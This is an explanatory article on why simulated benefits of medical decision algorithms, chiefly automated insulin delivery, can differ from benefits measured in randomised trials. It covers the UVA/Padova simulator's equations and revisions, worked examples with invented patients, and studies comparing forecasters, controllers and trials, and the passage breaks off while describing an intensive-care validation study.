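# The gap between simulated and clinical benefit in medical decision algorithms, and how trials test it

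## What is a simulated benefit, and how does it differ from a real one?

A medical decision algorithm is a program that recommends or carries out a treatment decision, such as how much insulin to give over the next few minutes or how much fluid to give a patient with a severe infection. Before trying a new algorithm on patients, developers usually test it on virtual patients, which are sets of equations that calculate a body's response to treatment, or use past patients' records to estimate how well it would have done. Either method gives an estimate of how much better the algorithm does than some other treatment. Real patients may benefit less than estimated, and occasionally more.

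Insulin dosing in type 1 diabetes has the most developed simulators of any such problem.

### Type 1 diabetes and the insulin loop

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the tissues. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 9.5 million people worldwide had the condition in 2025. All of them need insulin for life, either as several injections a day or through a pump that delivers it under the skin.

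Too little insulin leaves glucose high, and years of high glucose damage small blood vessels, including those of the eyes and kidneys. Too much insulin drives glucose too low (hypoglycaemia), which can cause stupor, unconsciousness or death. The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial reported in 1993 that intensive insulin treatment reduced the long-term damage but raised the risk of severe hypoglycaemia. Kovatchev (2012), in *Diabetes Technology*, calls balancing these risks a lifelong optimisation problem.

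No fixed dose of insulin can control glucose in type 1 diabetes. Exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin, and a meal rich in both fat and simple carbohydrate, such as pizza, keeps glucose high for a long time. Insulin delivered under the skin is slow to reach the blood, so a dose taken with a meal starts working after glucose has begun to rise. Each dose also changes the conditions for the next one. A healthy body responds to falling glucose by cutting its own insulin and releasing hormones that raise glucose. Type 1 diabetes impairs these defences, and repeated episodes of low glucose weaken them further, so an overdose today can make a low tomorrow more dangerous. The review *The ‘Designer’ Artificial Pancreas* describes the constant adjustment for food, activity and daily life as a considerable burden on patients and their families.

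Automated insulin delivery, also called closed loop or the artificial pancreas, takes over part of that work. A continuous glucose monitor, a sensor worn under the skin, measures glucose every few minutes. An algorithm uses each reading to compute a new insulin rate, the pump delivers it, and the sensor measures how glucose responds. The cycle repeats every 5 to 10 minutes. One common type of algorithm reacts to the level and movement of glucose. Another, model-predictive control, uses a small model of the patient to forecast glucose and picks the dose with the best forecast. According to the review *Closed-loop therapy*, the approved systems are all hybrids, meaning that the user still has to enter meals. A system that waits for a meal to show up in the readings doses late, because glucose in the fluid between cells, where the sensor sits, usually trails blood glucose by 4 to 10 minutes,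 and insulin also acts slowly.

The usual measures of glucose control are two percentages. Time in range is the share of time that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and time below range is the share under 70 mg/dL. The older measure, HbA1c, is a blood test that reflects average glucose over two or three months. Because it reflects an average, two people with the same HbA1c may have quite different days, one steady and the other swinging between high and low, as *Time in Range as a Marker of Concurrent Glycemic and Lipid Improvement* points out.

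In *Clinical Targets for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Interpretation* (Battelino, Danne and colleagues, 2019), an international panel recommends that most adults with diabetes spend more than 70% of the day in range (16 hours and 48 minutes) and less than 4% below it (just under an hour). For older and frailer people, the panel relaxes the first target to 50% and tightens the second to 1%. The two measures should be read together, because an algorithm can increase time in range by dosing insulin more aggressively and cause more lows as a result. The panel advises bringing time below range down to its target before working on the rest.

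### Three places to test an algorithm

The easiest way to compare treatments is in a simulated trial, also called an in silico trial, where researchers run two or more treatments on the same group of virtual patients and compare the scores. The best-known diabetes simulator, UVA/Padova, has 300 virtual patients, made up of 100 children, 100 adolescents and 100 adults. Its builders drew their parameters to span the variety of real patients. Kovatchev, one of the builders, reports that a day of closed-loop control takes under two seconds to simulate. At that rate, comparing two treatments in 100 virtual adults over a fortnight takes about an hour and a half of computing. In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted the simulator in place of animal trials of insulin algorithms. Three months later the first human trials began, with a control system that its designers had developed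 entirely in simulation. Kovatchev writes that simulation can test extreme situations and weed out bad designs, yet he calls it "a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials".

Researchers can also assess a policy using past records, and in hospital medicine this is often the main approach. A policy is any rule that maps the available information about a patient to an action. The method, called off-policy evaluation, uses the records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way to estimate how patients would have fared under the policy. It puts nobody at risk and costs little once the records exist. But a record holds only the outcome of the treatment the patient received, and doctors choose treatments partly for reasons that the record doesn't capture.

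*EHR-MPC*, a 2026 study of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), scored its policies both on patient records and on simulated patients. Even with more computing, scores from records vary widely when the new policy differs much from what the doctors did, and scores from simulation depend on how accurately the model represents patients.

A randomised trial avoids both, but it is expensive. According to *From Signal to Certainty*, the pivotal trials used for drug approval have a median cost of about $19 million, with $5.9 million for trials of 100 patients or fewer and up to $77.2 million for those above 1,000. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* gives around $41,413 per participant in industry trials and roughly £3,000 in publicly funded British ones. A trial of an insulin algorithm may cost less than a drug trial, but it would still cost far more than an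 hour and a half of computing.

The main reason nobody starts with patients is safety, not money. A badly tuned insulin controller can overdose a person who is asleep. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) tested a new controller only on virtual adults, simulating each for 44 days and scoring the last 14, and cited the safety-critical nature of insulin dosing as the reason for using no real patients. The problem is worse for reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to maximise a numerical reward, in its basic form by trial and error. *DeepEN* (2025), which presents a system for tube feeding in intensive care, describes trial and error on real patients as infeasible and evaluates the system on hospital records instead. Developers may also want to compare dozens of settings, and running a separate trial for each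 would be impractical.

### Why randomisation isolates an effect

Suppose a person using a new algorithm spends 67% of the time in range. To know how much the algorithm contributed, we would need to know how the same person would have done without it in the same weeks, which nobody can observe.

Comparing patients' glucose on the device with their glucose in the months before the study can mislead. People may join when their glucose is unusually bad, and some of them would have improved anyway. The study may also bring them a better sensor and regular calls from a nurse. Comparing them with people who did not choose the device can also mislead, because those who chose it may be richer or more diligent.

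Random assignment deals with all of these differences at once, including those nobody thought to measure. If chance alone decides who gets the algorithm, the two groups are alike on average in everything else. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) describes this design as "two exchangeable groups, one intervention, one contrast". Suppose Y(a) is the time in range that a person would have with the algorithm, and Y(c) is the same person's time in range with the comparator, the treatment researchers compare it with. The trial observes Y(a) in one group and Y(c) in the other. Because assignment doesn't depend on either quantity, the difference between the group averages estimates the average of Y(a) − Y(c) over everyone in the trial. The estimate still has some error due to chance, which shrinks as the trial grows.

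Unlike a trial, a simulator can run the same virtual patient through the same two weeks twice, once under each treatment, with identical meals and sensor noise, and so produce both Y(a) and Y(c). Only the treatment differs between the two runs. If the simulated benefit is wrong, the error therefore comes from the equations or the choice of days to simulate, and adding virtual patients will not reduce it.

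### The gap and its arithmetic

The simulation-to-clinic gap is the simulated benefit minus the benefit in a trial:

gap = (algorithm − comparator, in simulation) − (algorithm − comparator, in the trial)

In an invented example, time in range in simulation is 70% with the comparator and 82% with the algorithm, a benefit of 12 points, or nearly three hours a day. In a randomised trial, the figures are 62% and 67%, a benefit of 5 points, or one hour and twelve minutes a day. The gap between the simulated and clinical benefit is 7 points.

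The simulator overestimated the algorithm's result by 15 points (82 against 67 in the trial) and the comparator's by 8 points (70 against 62). The 7-point gap is the difference between these two errors. A simulator can therefore greatly overestimate how well everybody's glucose is controlled and still estimate the benefit correctly, as the second row shows. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Simulation: comparator, algorithm | Simulated benefit | Trial: comparator, algorithm | Trial benefit | Gap |
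|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm overshoots more | 70%, 82% | 12 | 62%, 67% | 5 | 7 |
| Both overshoot by 15 points | 77%, 82% | 5 | 62%, 67% | 5 | 0 |
| Comparator overshoots more | 70%, 73% | 3 | 62%, 67% | 5 | −2 |

High scores in both arms can shrink the simulated benefit, because a virtual patient who already spends 90% of the time in the target range can gain at most 10 percentage points.

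The negative gap in the last row is plausible because simulated trials, as Balmus and colleagues note, generally leave out missed treatment and dosing errors. If virtual patients count every meal correctly and never forget a dose, manual treatment does better in simulation than in real life, and an algorithm that helps mainly when patients forget doses has little to improve. Such an algorithm could show a larger benefit in a trial than in simulation.

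It is also a mistake to treat accurate predictions of outcomes as proof that a model predicts treatment effects accurately. Koyun collected 9,996 differences between treatment and comparator from 7,207 registered drug trials and trained a statistical model to predict them. He then trained a second copy on the same trials, with every field that identified the treatment removed. For yes-or-no outcomes, the full model had 21% less error than guessing the average every time, while the copy without treatment information had 30% less. The full model had learned about diseases, outcome measures and types of comparator, not about the treatments. Because it learned from registry text rather than physiology, the result doesn't show whether glucose simulators predict effects accurately, but it does show why a close match to one arm of a trial is weak evidence that a model predicts the difference between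 arms.

The subtraction also requires the simulation and the trial to share a comparator, an outcome, a kind of patient and a length of time. Statisticians call the exact effect that these choices define the estimand. If the simulation compared the algorithm with a fixed insulin rate and the trial compared it with an older automated system, the 7 points would reflect both the simulator's error and the difference in comparators. Chance also makes the gap uncertain. If the trial's 95% confidence interval ran from 2 to 8 points, the gap could plausibly lie anywhere from 4 to 10. Each outcome has its own gap, so a simulator might be right about time in range and wrong about time below it.

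### Three claims that run together

"The algorithm works" can mean that it beats the comparator on a set of equations, that it controls glucose better in people, or that it leaves people healthier. A simulated trial supports only the first claim. The second requires a trial in people. The third requires either a trial that follows patients to outcomes they would notice, or good evidence that the glucose score can stand in for those outcomes.

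Researchers are often careful to distinguish simulated benefit from real benefit. The paper on *DiabAgent* (2026), an AI agent for diabetes care, says that the gap between its simulator and real physiology limits what the results mean for patients. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) similarly warns that its scores, which are based on records, are not treatment effects or changes in mortality.

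Simulated and real benefit are still easily confused. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026), which covers how to check new versions of insulin software, acknowledges that its simulator is not guaranteed to match everyday use one-to-one, yet its next sentence presents the simulations as demonstrating "clinical equivalence". The simulations can only show that two versions of the software behave alike on the model. To prevent this confusion, Zhao (2026) proposes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that every study name the highest stage of evidence it has reached, from retrospective analysis up to randomised evaluation and monitored use.

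The evidence that better glucose control improves health is stronger than the evidence that simulated gains carry over to patients, but it is partly indirect. According to the *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices*, three trials in the 1990s linked lower HbA1c to less small-vessel disease. The case for time in range rests mostly on that link. When Battelino and colleagues set their targets in 2019, nobody had yet run long-term trials to show how sensor scores relate to patients' later health. They had correlations, including a rule of thumb that 10 more points of time in range go with a fall in HbA1c of about half a percentage point. By that rule, the simulation in the invented example would lead a doctor to expect HbA1c to fall by about 0.6 percentage points, while patients in the trial would see a fall of about 0.25.

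## How does a virtual patient work, and where does it go wrong?

A virtual patient is a list of numbers, such as how fast the stomach empties and how strongly the liver responds to insulin. All virtual patients share a set of equations that use these numbers to simulate how the body digests food and uses glucose. The computer starts from the current amounts of glucose and insulin, calculates how fast each is changing, uses those rates to estimate the amounts a short time later, and repeats. Errors can come from the equations or the numbers, and both leave out some things that happen to real people.

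### Inside the UVA/Padova simulator

The simulator, built at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova, divides the body into compartments that behave like tanks connected by pipes. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes a model with 26 free parameters for each virtual patient.

In the model, food passes through two stomach compartments, one for solids and one for liquids, and then through a single gut compartment into the blood. The rate at which the stomach empties depends on how much is in it, so doubling a meal changes the timing of the glucose curve as well as its height. Insulin from the pump enters the tissue under the skin as clustered molecules, which have to break into single ones before they reach the blood. The model represents these two stages with two compartments, which produce much of the delay that makes insulin dosing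 hard.

Glucose itself sits in two compartments, one for the blood and the tissues that exchange with it quickly, the other for slower tissues such as muscle. The brain and red blood cells take glucose from the first at a constant rate, whether or not insulin is present. Muscle and fat take it from the second at a rate that depends on insulin:

uptake = (V₀ + V₁·X) · G_t / (K + G_t)

Here G_t is the glucose in the slow tissues, X is the delayed action of insulin, and V₀, V₁ and K are personal constants. Uptake rises with glucose but levels off, because the tissues can only absorb so much. The liver adds glucose to the blood at a rate that falls as glucose or insulin rises:

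production = k₁ − k₂·G_p − k₃·X_L

G_p is the glucose in the blood, and X_L is a second delayed insulin signal specific to the liver. The kidneys remove glucose once it passes a threshold.

The controller receives glucose readings from a sensor model, which alters the virtual patient's true glucose by adding the lag between blood and tissue fluid, a calibration error and random error. The random errors are correlated in time, so a reading that is too high tends to be followed by another that is too high. Independent errors would make the controller's task unrealistically easy, because averaging a few readings would cancel most of them. Kovatchev and colleagues compared the sensor model with 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients, and found that 68.5% of errors were within 10 mg/dL in the real sensors, against 66.7% in the simulated ones. A pump model then delivers insulin in the small steps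 of a real pump. Both models describe devices that are working normally.

Each of the 300 virtual people is a random draw of the whole parameter list from a statistical distribution that preserves the correlations between parameters. When the builders released the first version in 2008, they had reliable distributions only for adults without diabetes. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) explain in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* that the team created the virtual patients, including the original 100 children, by keeping the spread of that population and shifting its averages. They raised the liver's glucose output for type 1 diabetes, then raised insulin sensitivity for children and lowered it for adolescents.

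Random draws can also produce people who could not exist. For the 2013 version, the team discarded anyone whose glucose would settle below 300 mg/dL without insulin, anyone who needed implausibly little insulin for a meal, and anyone whose combination of parameters was too far from the centre of the distribution. The team also changed how it calculated each person's carbohydrate ratio, the grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. In 2008, the ratio came from the largest dose that kept glucose from falling below 95% of its fasting level after a 50 g meal. The 2013 rule also limited peak glucose and required glucose to be close to its starting level three hours later. The average ratio for adults rose from 10.5 to 15.9 grams per unit, so a virtual adult with the average ratio would take 3.1 units for a 50 g meal instead of 4.8.

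Many studies use far fewer than 300 virtual patients. The commercial version 3.2 that Olçomendy, Cassany and colleagues (2022) used in *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* has 33, and one of its 11 adults is an average of the others. Simglucose, an open-source copy written in Python, has 30 and remains a common test bed. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) ran its experiments on 20 of those 30. Small groups matter most for safety. If a controller would harm only the most insulin-sensitive 1% of patients, a random sample of ten adults has about a 10% chance of including one of them, and a sample of 100 has about a 63% chance.

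### One meal and one dose in a smaller model

The same logic is easier to follow in the minimal model, which the physiologist Richard Bergman and his colleagues developed decades before the simulator. It has one glucose compartment and one equation for insulin's action:

dG/dt = S_G·(G_b − G) − X·G + Ra/V

dX/dt = −p₂·X + p₂·S_I·(I − I_b)

G is blood glucose, and G_b is the level it returns to when nothing disturbs it. S_G is how strongly it returns there without extra insulin. Ra is the rate at which a meal delivers glucose to the blood, and V is the volume that glucose spreads through. X is insulin's action, which follows the insulin level I with a delay set by p₂. I_b is the resting insulin level, and S_I is the person's insulin sensitivity. Because X multiplies G, the same amount of insulin removes more glucose when glucose is high.

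For the meal, Deichmann, Bachmann and colleagues (2023), in *New model of glucose-insulin regulation characterizes effects of physical activity*, use a standard curve that rises and then fades:

Ra(t) = f·D·(t/τ²)·e^(−t/τ)

D is the carbohydrate eaten, f the fraction that reaches the blood, and τ the time at which delivery peaks.

Patient A is an invented adult whose blood glucose starts at 120 mg/dL and who eats 50 g of carbohydrate and takes 3 units of insulin at the same time. 90% of the carbohydrate reaches the blood, with delivery peaking at 40 minutes, and V is 180 decilitres. The whole meal would therefore raise blood glucose by 250 mg/dL if no glucose were removed. S_G is 0.01 per minute, p₂ is 0.02 per minute, and S_I is 0.0005 per minute for each µU/mL of insulin. The dose raises blood insulin along a curve of the same shape as the meal's, peaking at 50 minutes, with a total area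 of 800 µU/mL × minutes for each unit.

One hour after the meal, glucose is 186 mg/dL. Digestion is adding 2.1 mg/dL per minute, while the pull towards 120 removes 0.7 and insulin removes 1.0, so glucose is still rising by about 0.5 mg/dL per minute. At two hours, digestion adds only 0.9 while the other two terms remove 0.5 and 1.1, so glucose is falling. Over the whole afternoon, simulated glucose peaks at 189 mg/dL after about an hour and a quarter and is 119 mg/dL at four hours, so three units looks like the right dose.

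### What each revision added

The simulator's builders have changed its modeled physiology twice, and each change shows what users had been testing against before.

The 2008 version underestimated low glucose, as Resalat, El Youssef and colleagues (2019) note in *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. In that version, insulin's effect did not strengthen as glucose fell. Clamp experiments, in which researchers infuse insulin at a steady rate and adjust a glucose drip to hold the patient at a chosen level, had shown that insulin acts more strongly on the tissues once glucose drops below a threshold. The 2013 version therefore multiplies insulin's action by a factor that is 1 at the patient's usual glucose, increases as glucose falls and stops increasing at 60 mg/dL. It also adds glucagon, the hormone that makes the liver release glucose. Virtual patients'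 glucagon release weakens the longer they have had diabetes. The 2008 population had ages but no disease durations, so the developers assigned each virtual patient an age of onset, drawn from studies of when the disease begins.

The evidence for the low-glucose equation was thin. Dalla Man and colleagues lowered the glucose of 32 adults with type 1 diabetes by 1 mg/dL per minute until it reached 50. They fitted an extended minimal model to the readings above 60 and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were lower than the measurements. The team had expected this and attributed the difference to the body's hormonal defence against low glucose, which the model left out. But without a tracer (labelled glucose) to measure the liver's output separately, they could not distinguish the effect of the missing hormones from an error in the new insulin term.

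The correction then went too far. According to Resalat and colleagues, the 2013 version significantly overestimated time in low glucose when compared with recorded patients, whereas the earlier version had underestimated it. A later fit to data from 47 people estimated their insulin sensitivity at about 30% below the simulator's standard values.

Eight years after the simulator's release, Visentin, Dalla Man and Cobelli (2016), in *One-Day Bayesian Cloning of Type 1 Diabetes Subjects*, were the first to estimate the model's parameters from the data of people with type 1 diabetes. They used measurements from three 23-hour stays, each with a dinner, a breakfast and a lunch. They found that each person's insulin sensitivity varied over the day, without a specific pattern.

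In earlier versions of the simulator, a virtual patient's insulin sensitivity was the same at breakfast as at midnight. Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues sought to add daily variation in *Circadian variability of insulin sensitivity*. They found lower sensitivity after breakfast than after lunch or dinner, although their group was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. The 2017 version includes changes in sensitivity over the day and the rise in glucose that many people have at night. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) write in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* that these additions extend the simulator's valid range from one meal to one day. This implies that multi-day tests on the older versions were outside their valid range. Later work added newer fast-acting and long-acting insulins, as *In Silico Head-to-Head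 Comparison* (2020) describes.

Not every user has these improvements. Version 3.2, which Olçomendy and colleagues used in 2022, rests on the 2013 equations and keeps insulin sensitivity constant over the day. They acknowledge that this can limit how their multi-meal simulations are interpreted. Other researchers add the variation themselves. *Unannounced Meals in the Artificial Pancreas* (2018) varied sensitivity in a 24-hour wave by up to 30% in either direction, and at every meal varied insulin absorption by up to 30% and meal absorption by up to 10%. Two studies that both report results "on the UVA/Padova simulator" may therefore have tested their controllers under quite different conditions.

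### Exercise, illness and slow change

Exercise changes glucose in several ways at once. Deichmann and colleagues describe muscles taking in more glucose without insulin, while the liver releases more to compensate. Insulin sensitivity also rises and can stay raised for up to 48 hours, which is why a person's glucose can drop too low in the night after an afternoon run. During long exercise the liver's stores may run out, and glucose then falls faster. Very intense exercise can instead raise glucose, because stress hormones make the liver release more glucose than the muscles use.

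The simulator's builders tried out exercise equations in a simulation study, but *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* (2022) describes the simulator as not modelling physical activity. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists rigid handling of exercise and limited handling of meals rich in fat or protein among the limits of the 2017 version.

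Resalat and colleagues built an open-source alternative partly for this reason. Their model multiplies insulin's effect during exercise by two factors, one for the extra glucose the muscles take up and one for the extra insulin that reaches them. At 60% of a person's maximum oxygen consumption, with half of the muscle mass active, the factors settle at about 2.2 each, which makes insulin's effect on glucose use in the tissues nearly five times what it is at rest. A controller that has been run only on resting patients has not had to handle a change that large.

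Illness is even harder to simulate. An infection can raise the need for insulin for days, and neither the 2013 nor the 2017 revision added a model of it. Growth, weight change, the menstrual cycle and a new job all shift insulin needs over weeks or months, and these are missing too. Visentin, Dalla Man and Cobelli left variation over weeks and months to future work with longer recordings. If a virtual patient's body stays the same throughout a three-month simulated trial, the last week is no harder than the first. This favours algorithms tuned carefully at the start over algorithms that adapt, because nothing happens that would require adapting.

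### Doses that nobody gave

A treatment comparison asks what would happen under a different dose, and data from ordinary treatment may hold little information about that.

Patient B, also invented, has slightly higher insulin sensitivity than patient A (0.0006 instead of 0.0005), a much weaker pull back towards 120 mg/dL without extra insulin (S_G of 0.003 instead of 0.01), and a somewhat larger volume (200 decilitres instead of 180). Everything else is the same. Both eat the same 50 g meal, and the table gives their glucose in mg/dL after three different insulin doses.

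| Insulin dose | Patient A: peak | Patient A: at 4 hours | Patient B: peak | Patient B: at 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 189 | 119 | 189 | 117 |
| 6 units | 168 | 89 | 161 | 64 |
| None | 234 | 175 | 276 | 257 |

With the usual 3 units, the two glucose curves stay within 3 mg/dL of each other for all four hours, a difference too small for any sensor to detect. With 6 units, A stays in the target range, while B drops below 70 mg/dL after about three and a half hours and is still falling at four hours. If B were the real person and A the virtual patient that a researcher had fitted to B's records, the fit would look excellent, but the simulation would wrongly show that a double dose was safe.

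Models that learn everything from data can fail more completely, because people take insulin in proportion to what they eat. For the 2013 virtual adults, one unit of insulin on average offsets about 16 g of carbohydrate and lowers glucose by about 40 mg/dL, so each gram raises glucose by about 2.5 mg/dL. If someone eats 48 g and takes 3 units, the food raises their glucose by 120 mg/dL and the insulin lowers it by the same amount. A model that has learned these effects predicts no lasting change, but so does a model that has learned that food and insulin both do nothing. As long as the person doses correctly, we can't tell from their records which model is right.

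Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting*, measured what this does to a controller. They generated 100 days of data for each of ten virtual adults, who took a steady background supply of insulin and a dose calculated for each meal. To make the data more realistic, they had the virtual adults misjudge their carbohydrate by up to 20% and take their insulin up to 15 minutes early or late. They then trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence of past values, to forecast each person's glucose. They compared it with the forecaster in Loop, an open-source insulin system whose formulas treat carbohydrate and insulin separately.

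The neural network was much better than Loop by the field's usual test, with a typical error at 30 minutes of 11.57 mg/dL compared with 18.46. Lee and colleagues then used each forecaster to choose doses. At every meal, a controller drew 50 possible doses at random, used the forecaster to predict the next four hours under each, and gave the dose with the lowest predicted risk. The virtual adults had a median time in range of 77.14% with the neural network and 86.20% with Loop, a difference of about two hours and ten minutes a day. They also spent more time in low glucose with the neural network.

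The forecast errors explain the reversal. The network's typical error at four hours was 22.73 mg/dL when a meal and a dose were paired as in the training data, and 62.83 mg/dL when the pairing was unfamiliar. Loop's error was about 50 mg/dL in both cases. When the researchers gave the network a meal alone or a dose alone, it tended to underestimate the effect and sometimes got its direction wrong. A controller that searches 50 doses for the best one will mostly evaluate unfamiliar pairs, and it will pick those with overly optimistic forecasts.

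Both scores come from the simulator, so the experiment can't show how either system would perform in patients. It does show that a better forecast doesn't always make a better controller, because the systems differed only in their forecasters. Lee and colleagues found the same link between carbohydrate and insulin in a widely used set of real patients' records, and they expect machine learning to become the better approach eventually if researchers train it to predict the effects of each separately.

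In *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* (October 2026), Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues looked for the problem in real people's data. They trained neural networks on the records of 25 people with type 1 diabetes, 13 from a Manchester study and 12 from an American one. Each network was a candidate digital twin, a virtual patient fitted to one real person. The researchers then added between 2 and 15 units to the network's insulin input, had it forecast glucose two hours ahead, and measured how the prediction changed with each extra unit. The change should be negative, because insulin lowers glucose.

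A plain network predicted glucose five minutes ahead with the smallest error in both groups. Its predicted glucose fell by an average of 2.0 mg/dL per extra unit of insulin in the Manchester group and 0.5 in the American group, but rose for 6 of the 25 people. Another version was penalized in training for predicting that insulin raises glucose or that carbohydrate lowers it. Its forecasts were less accurate, but its predicted glucose fell by 5.2 and 3.4 mg/dL per unit in the two groups and rose for only one person. When the penalty was removed and nothing else changed, the twins of 11 people predicted, on average, that more insulin means higher glucose. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this happens because people often take insulin when their glucose is high or rising, so insulin and high glucose appear together in the records.

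None of the networks predicted glucose an hour or two ahead as accurately as repeating the last reading. At two hours, repeating the last reading gave a typical error of 58.9 mg/dL in the Manchester group, compared with 64.2 mg/dL for the best network. But that forecast doesn't respond to insulin, so choosing a twin by accuracy would have meant choosing one that can't be used to compare doses.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested only the direction of the response, but its size is also doubtful. According to the Manchester participants' own settings, a unit of insulin lowers their glucose by 32 mg/dL on average, six times the response of the version with the penalty. Two hours is too short to see a dose's full effect, which explains some of the difference but probably not most of it. The study covered only 25 people and one family of networks, so it is also weak evidence about other designs.

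The UVA/Padova simulator avoids the crudest of these errors because its builders wrote the direction of insulin's effect into the equations. It can still get the size of the effect wrong, as with patients A and B. The best protection is data from people deliberately given unusual doses under supervision. Clamp experiments provide such data, but only for a few hours at a time in a few dozen volunteers.

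### When the controller shares the simulator's equations

Many controllers contain a model of the patient, and the simulator is an obvious source for it. Olçomendy and colleagues dropped the five equations that describe glucagon from the simulator's 18, derived a family of simpler models from the other 13, and designed one controller to work for the whole family. They then tested it on the same simulator. For a second controller, they used a search algorithm to tune two settings for each virtual adult, again on the simulator.

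Testing a controller on a virtual patient whose equations it already holds is a sensible way to find out whether the design can work at all, but it leaves out the most likely cause of failure, an inaccurate model of the patient. Suppose a controller holds patient A's equations and may give any insulin dose that keeps predicted glucose above 80 mg/dL. It can then give 6 units for a 50 g meal. In a simulator that uses the same equations, glucose falls no lower than 89 mg/dL, as predicted, and the controller passes. In patient B, the same dose causes low blood glucose. Adding more virtual patients would help only if some of them resembled B and the controller did not have each one's true parameters.

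Olçomendy and colleagues included sensor noise and variation between virtual people, which make the test somewhat harder but don't change the form of the equations. If the real liver responds to insulin in a way that no choice of parameters can reproduce, every virtual patient is wrong in the same direction, and so is the controller.

One remedy is to test on a simulator built on a different model. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy* tested its controller on the 99 virtual patients of Resalat and colleagues, whose equations come from another research group's model and include exercise. The two models' parameters did not correspond, so the researchers first had to estimate their own model's values from simulated data, much as they would with a real patient. This is a more demanding test, but both models may still leave out the same things, since neither group could include what nobody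 had measured.

More flexible controllers have more opportunity to learn a simulator's peculiarities. In *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control*, Beolet, Adenis and colleagues (2023) point to an earlier controller, trained by trial and error on a simulator, that kept insulin low while glucose stayed above 225 mg/dL for the whole period after a meal. They suspect this happened because glucose in the simulator always comes down again some time after eating, so a controller could learn that waiting is safe. In a real person, glucose may level off high and stay there. They argue that simple controllers are fairly robust to this kind of error because they have too few settings to exploit it. As an alternative to simulators, they propose training on patient data, which their employer, the automated insulin system company Diabeloop, has in large quantities. Their argument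 doesn't depend on this affiliation, but patient records have the problem that Lee and colleagues describe.

### What simulators do well

A simulator's main uses are weeding out bad designs and testing dangerous situations, and Kovatchev and colleagues gave an example of each.

One example of a bad design is a controller that reacts to the level of glucose and how it is changing, but has no information about meals. On a virtual patient eating three meals a day, it gave too much insulin after each meal and caused low glucose a few hours later. Researchers had already seen this in patients, so the simulator reproduced a known fault rather than predicting a new one. Still, a developer with a similar design could have found the fault in an afternoon without causing low glucose in a patient.

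In one simulation, an insulin pump sticks at its maximum rate of 150 units an hour until it has emptied all 300 units into the patient. A very insulin-sensitive virtual patient who started at 110 mg/dL reached 70 mg/dL in 37.5 minutes, while an insensitive one took more than two hours. An engineer could use these figures, which no trial could safely produce, to decide how quickly an alarm has to sound.

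The stuck pump is also the case where the model has the least evidence behind it, because nobody has given volunteers doses like that. The 2008 version that produced the 37.5-minute figure did not model how insulin's effect strengthens as glucose falls, so a real patient might have less time. An alarm designed around that figure would need a wide margin.

Failing a simulated test is usually more informative than passing one. Real patients exercise, fall ill and eat pizza, so a controller that can't manage a virtual patient who does none of these things is unlikely to manage a real one. But the simulator has erred in both directions. The 2008 version simulated low glucose too rarely, so it could pass a controller that gives too much insulin. The 2013 version simulated it too often, so it could reject a controller that would have been safe.

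## How closely have simulations matched trials?

A simulator's faults matter most when they change the comparison between two treatments. Researchers can check for this directly by running the same comparison on virtual and real patients, but they seldom do. According to the review *Digital Twin Applications in Diabetes Management*, nine studies tested digital twins by simulation and only four in clinical trials. Most existing paired comparisons simulate a trial that had already finished. A few test an algorithm in simulation and then in its first patients.

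### Reproducing a finished trial

*The identifiable virtual patient model* (2012), an early comparison, repeated a paediatric clinical study on ten virtual adults, which the researchers had earlier fitted to real people. The clinical study had compared an insulin controller that reacted only to glucose readings with the same controller plus half of the usual insulin dose at each meal. Adding the half dose lowered the average peak glucose after a meal from 231 to 205 mg/dL in the simulation and from 226 to 194 mg/dL in the patients. The simulation therefore slightly understated the benefit, at 26 mg/dL compared with 32 mg/dL.

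The researchers also tested whether the dose worked differently in simulation and in patients, and found no significant difference (interaction p = 0.83). But glucose peaks varied a lot, with standard deviations between 33 and 51 mg/dL, and the clinical study covered only 17 patient-days, so the analysis would probably have missed a gap of 10 or 15 mg/dL. The virtual adults needed carbohydrate for low glucose 7 times in 20 days, about twice the rate of the real patients, who needed it 3 times in 17 days. That difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.29).

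Chase, Suhaimi and colleagues (2010), in *Validation of a model-based virtual trials method for tight glycemic control*, had more patients to work with. They used Glucontrol, a trial that randomised intensive-care patients to an insulin protocol aiming for 80 to 110 mg/dL or to one aiming for 140 to 180. From 211 of the 350 patients at the Liège centre, they built virtual patients with this equation for blood glucose:

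dG/dt = −p_G·G − S_I(t)·G·Q/(1 + α_G·Q) + (P + EGP − CNS)/V_G

G is blood glucose, and Q is the insulin acting in the tissues. P is glucose from feeding, EGP is the liver's glucose output, CNS is the brain's glucose uptake, and V_G is the volume that glucose spreads through. The constant p_G sets how fast glucose falls without insulin, and α_G makes insulin's effect level off at high doses. Only the insulin sensitivity S_I varies from patient to patient, and the researchers estimated a new value for every hour of each stay.

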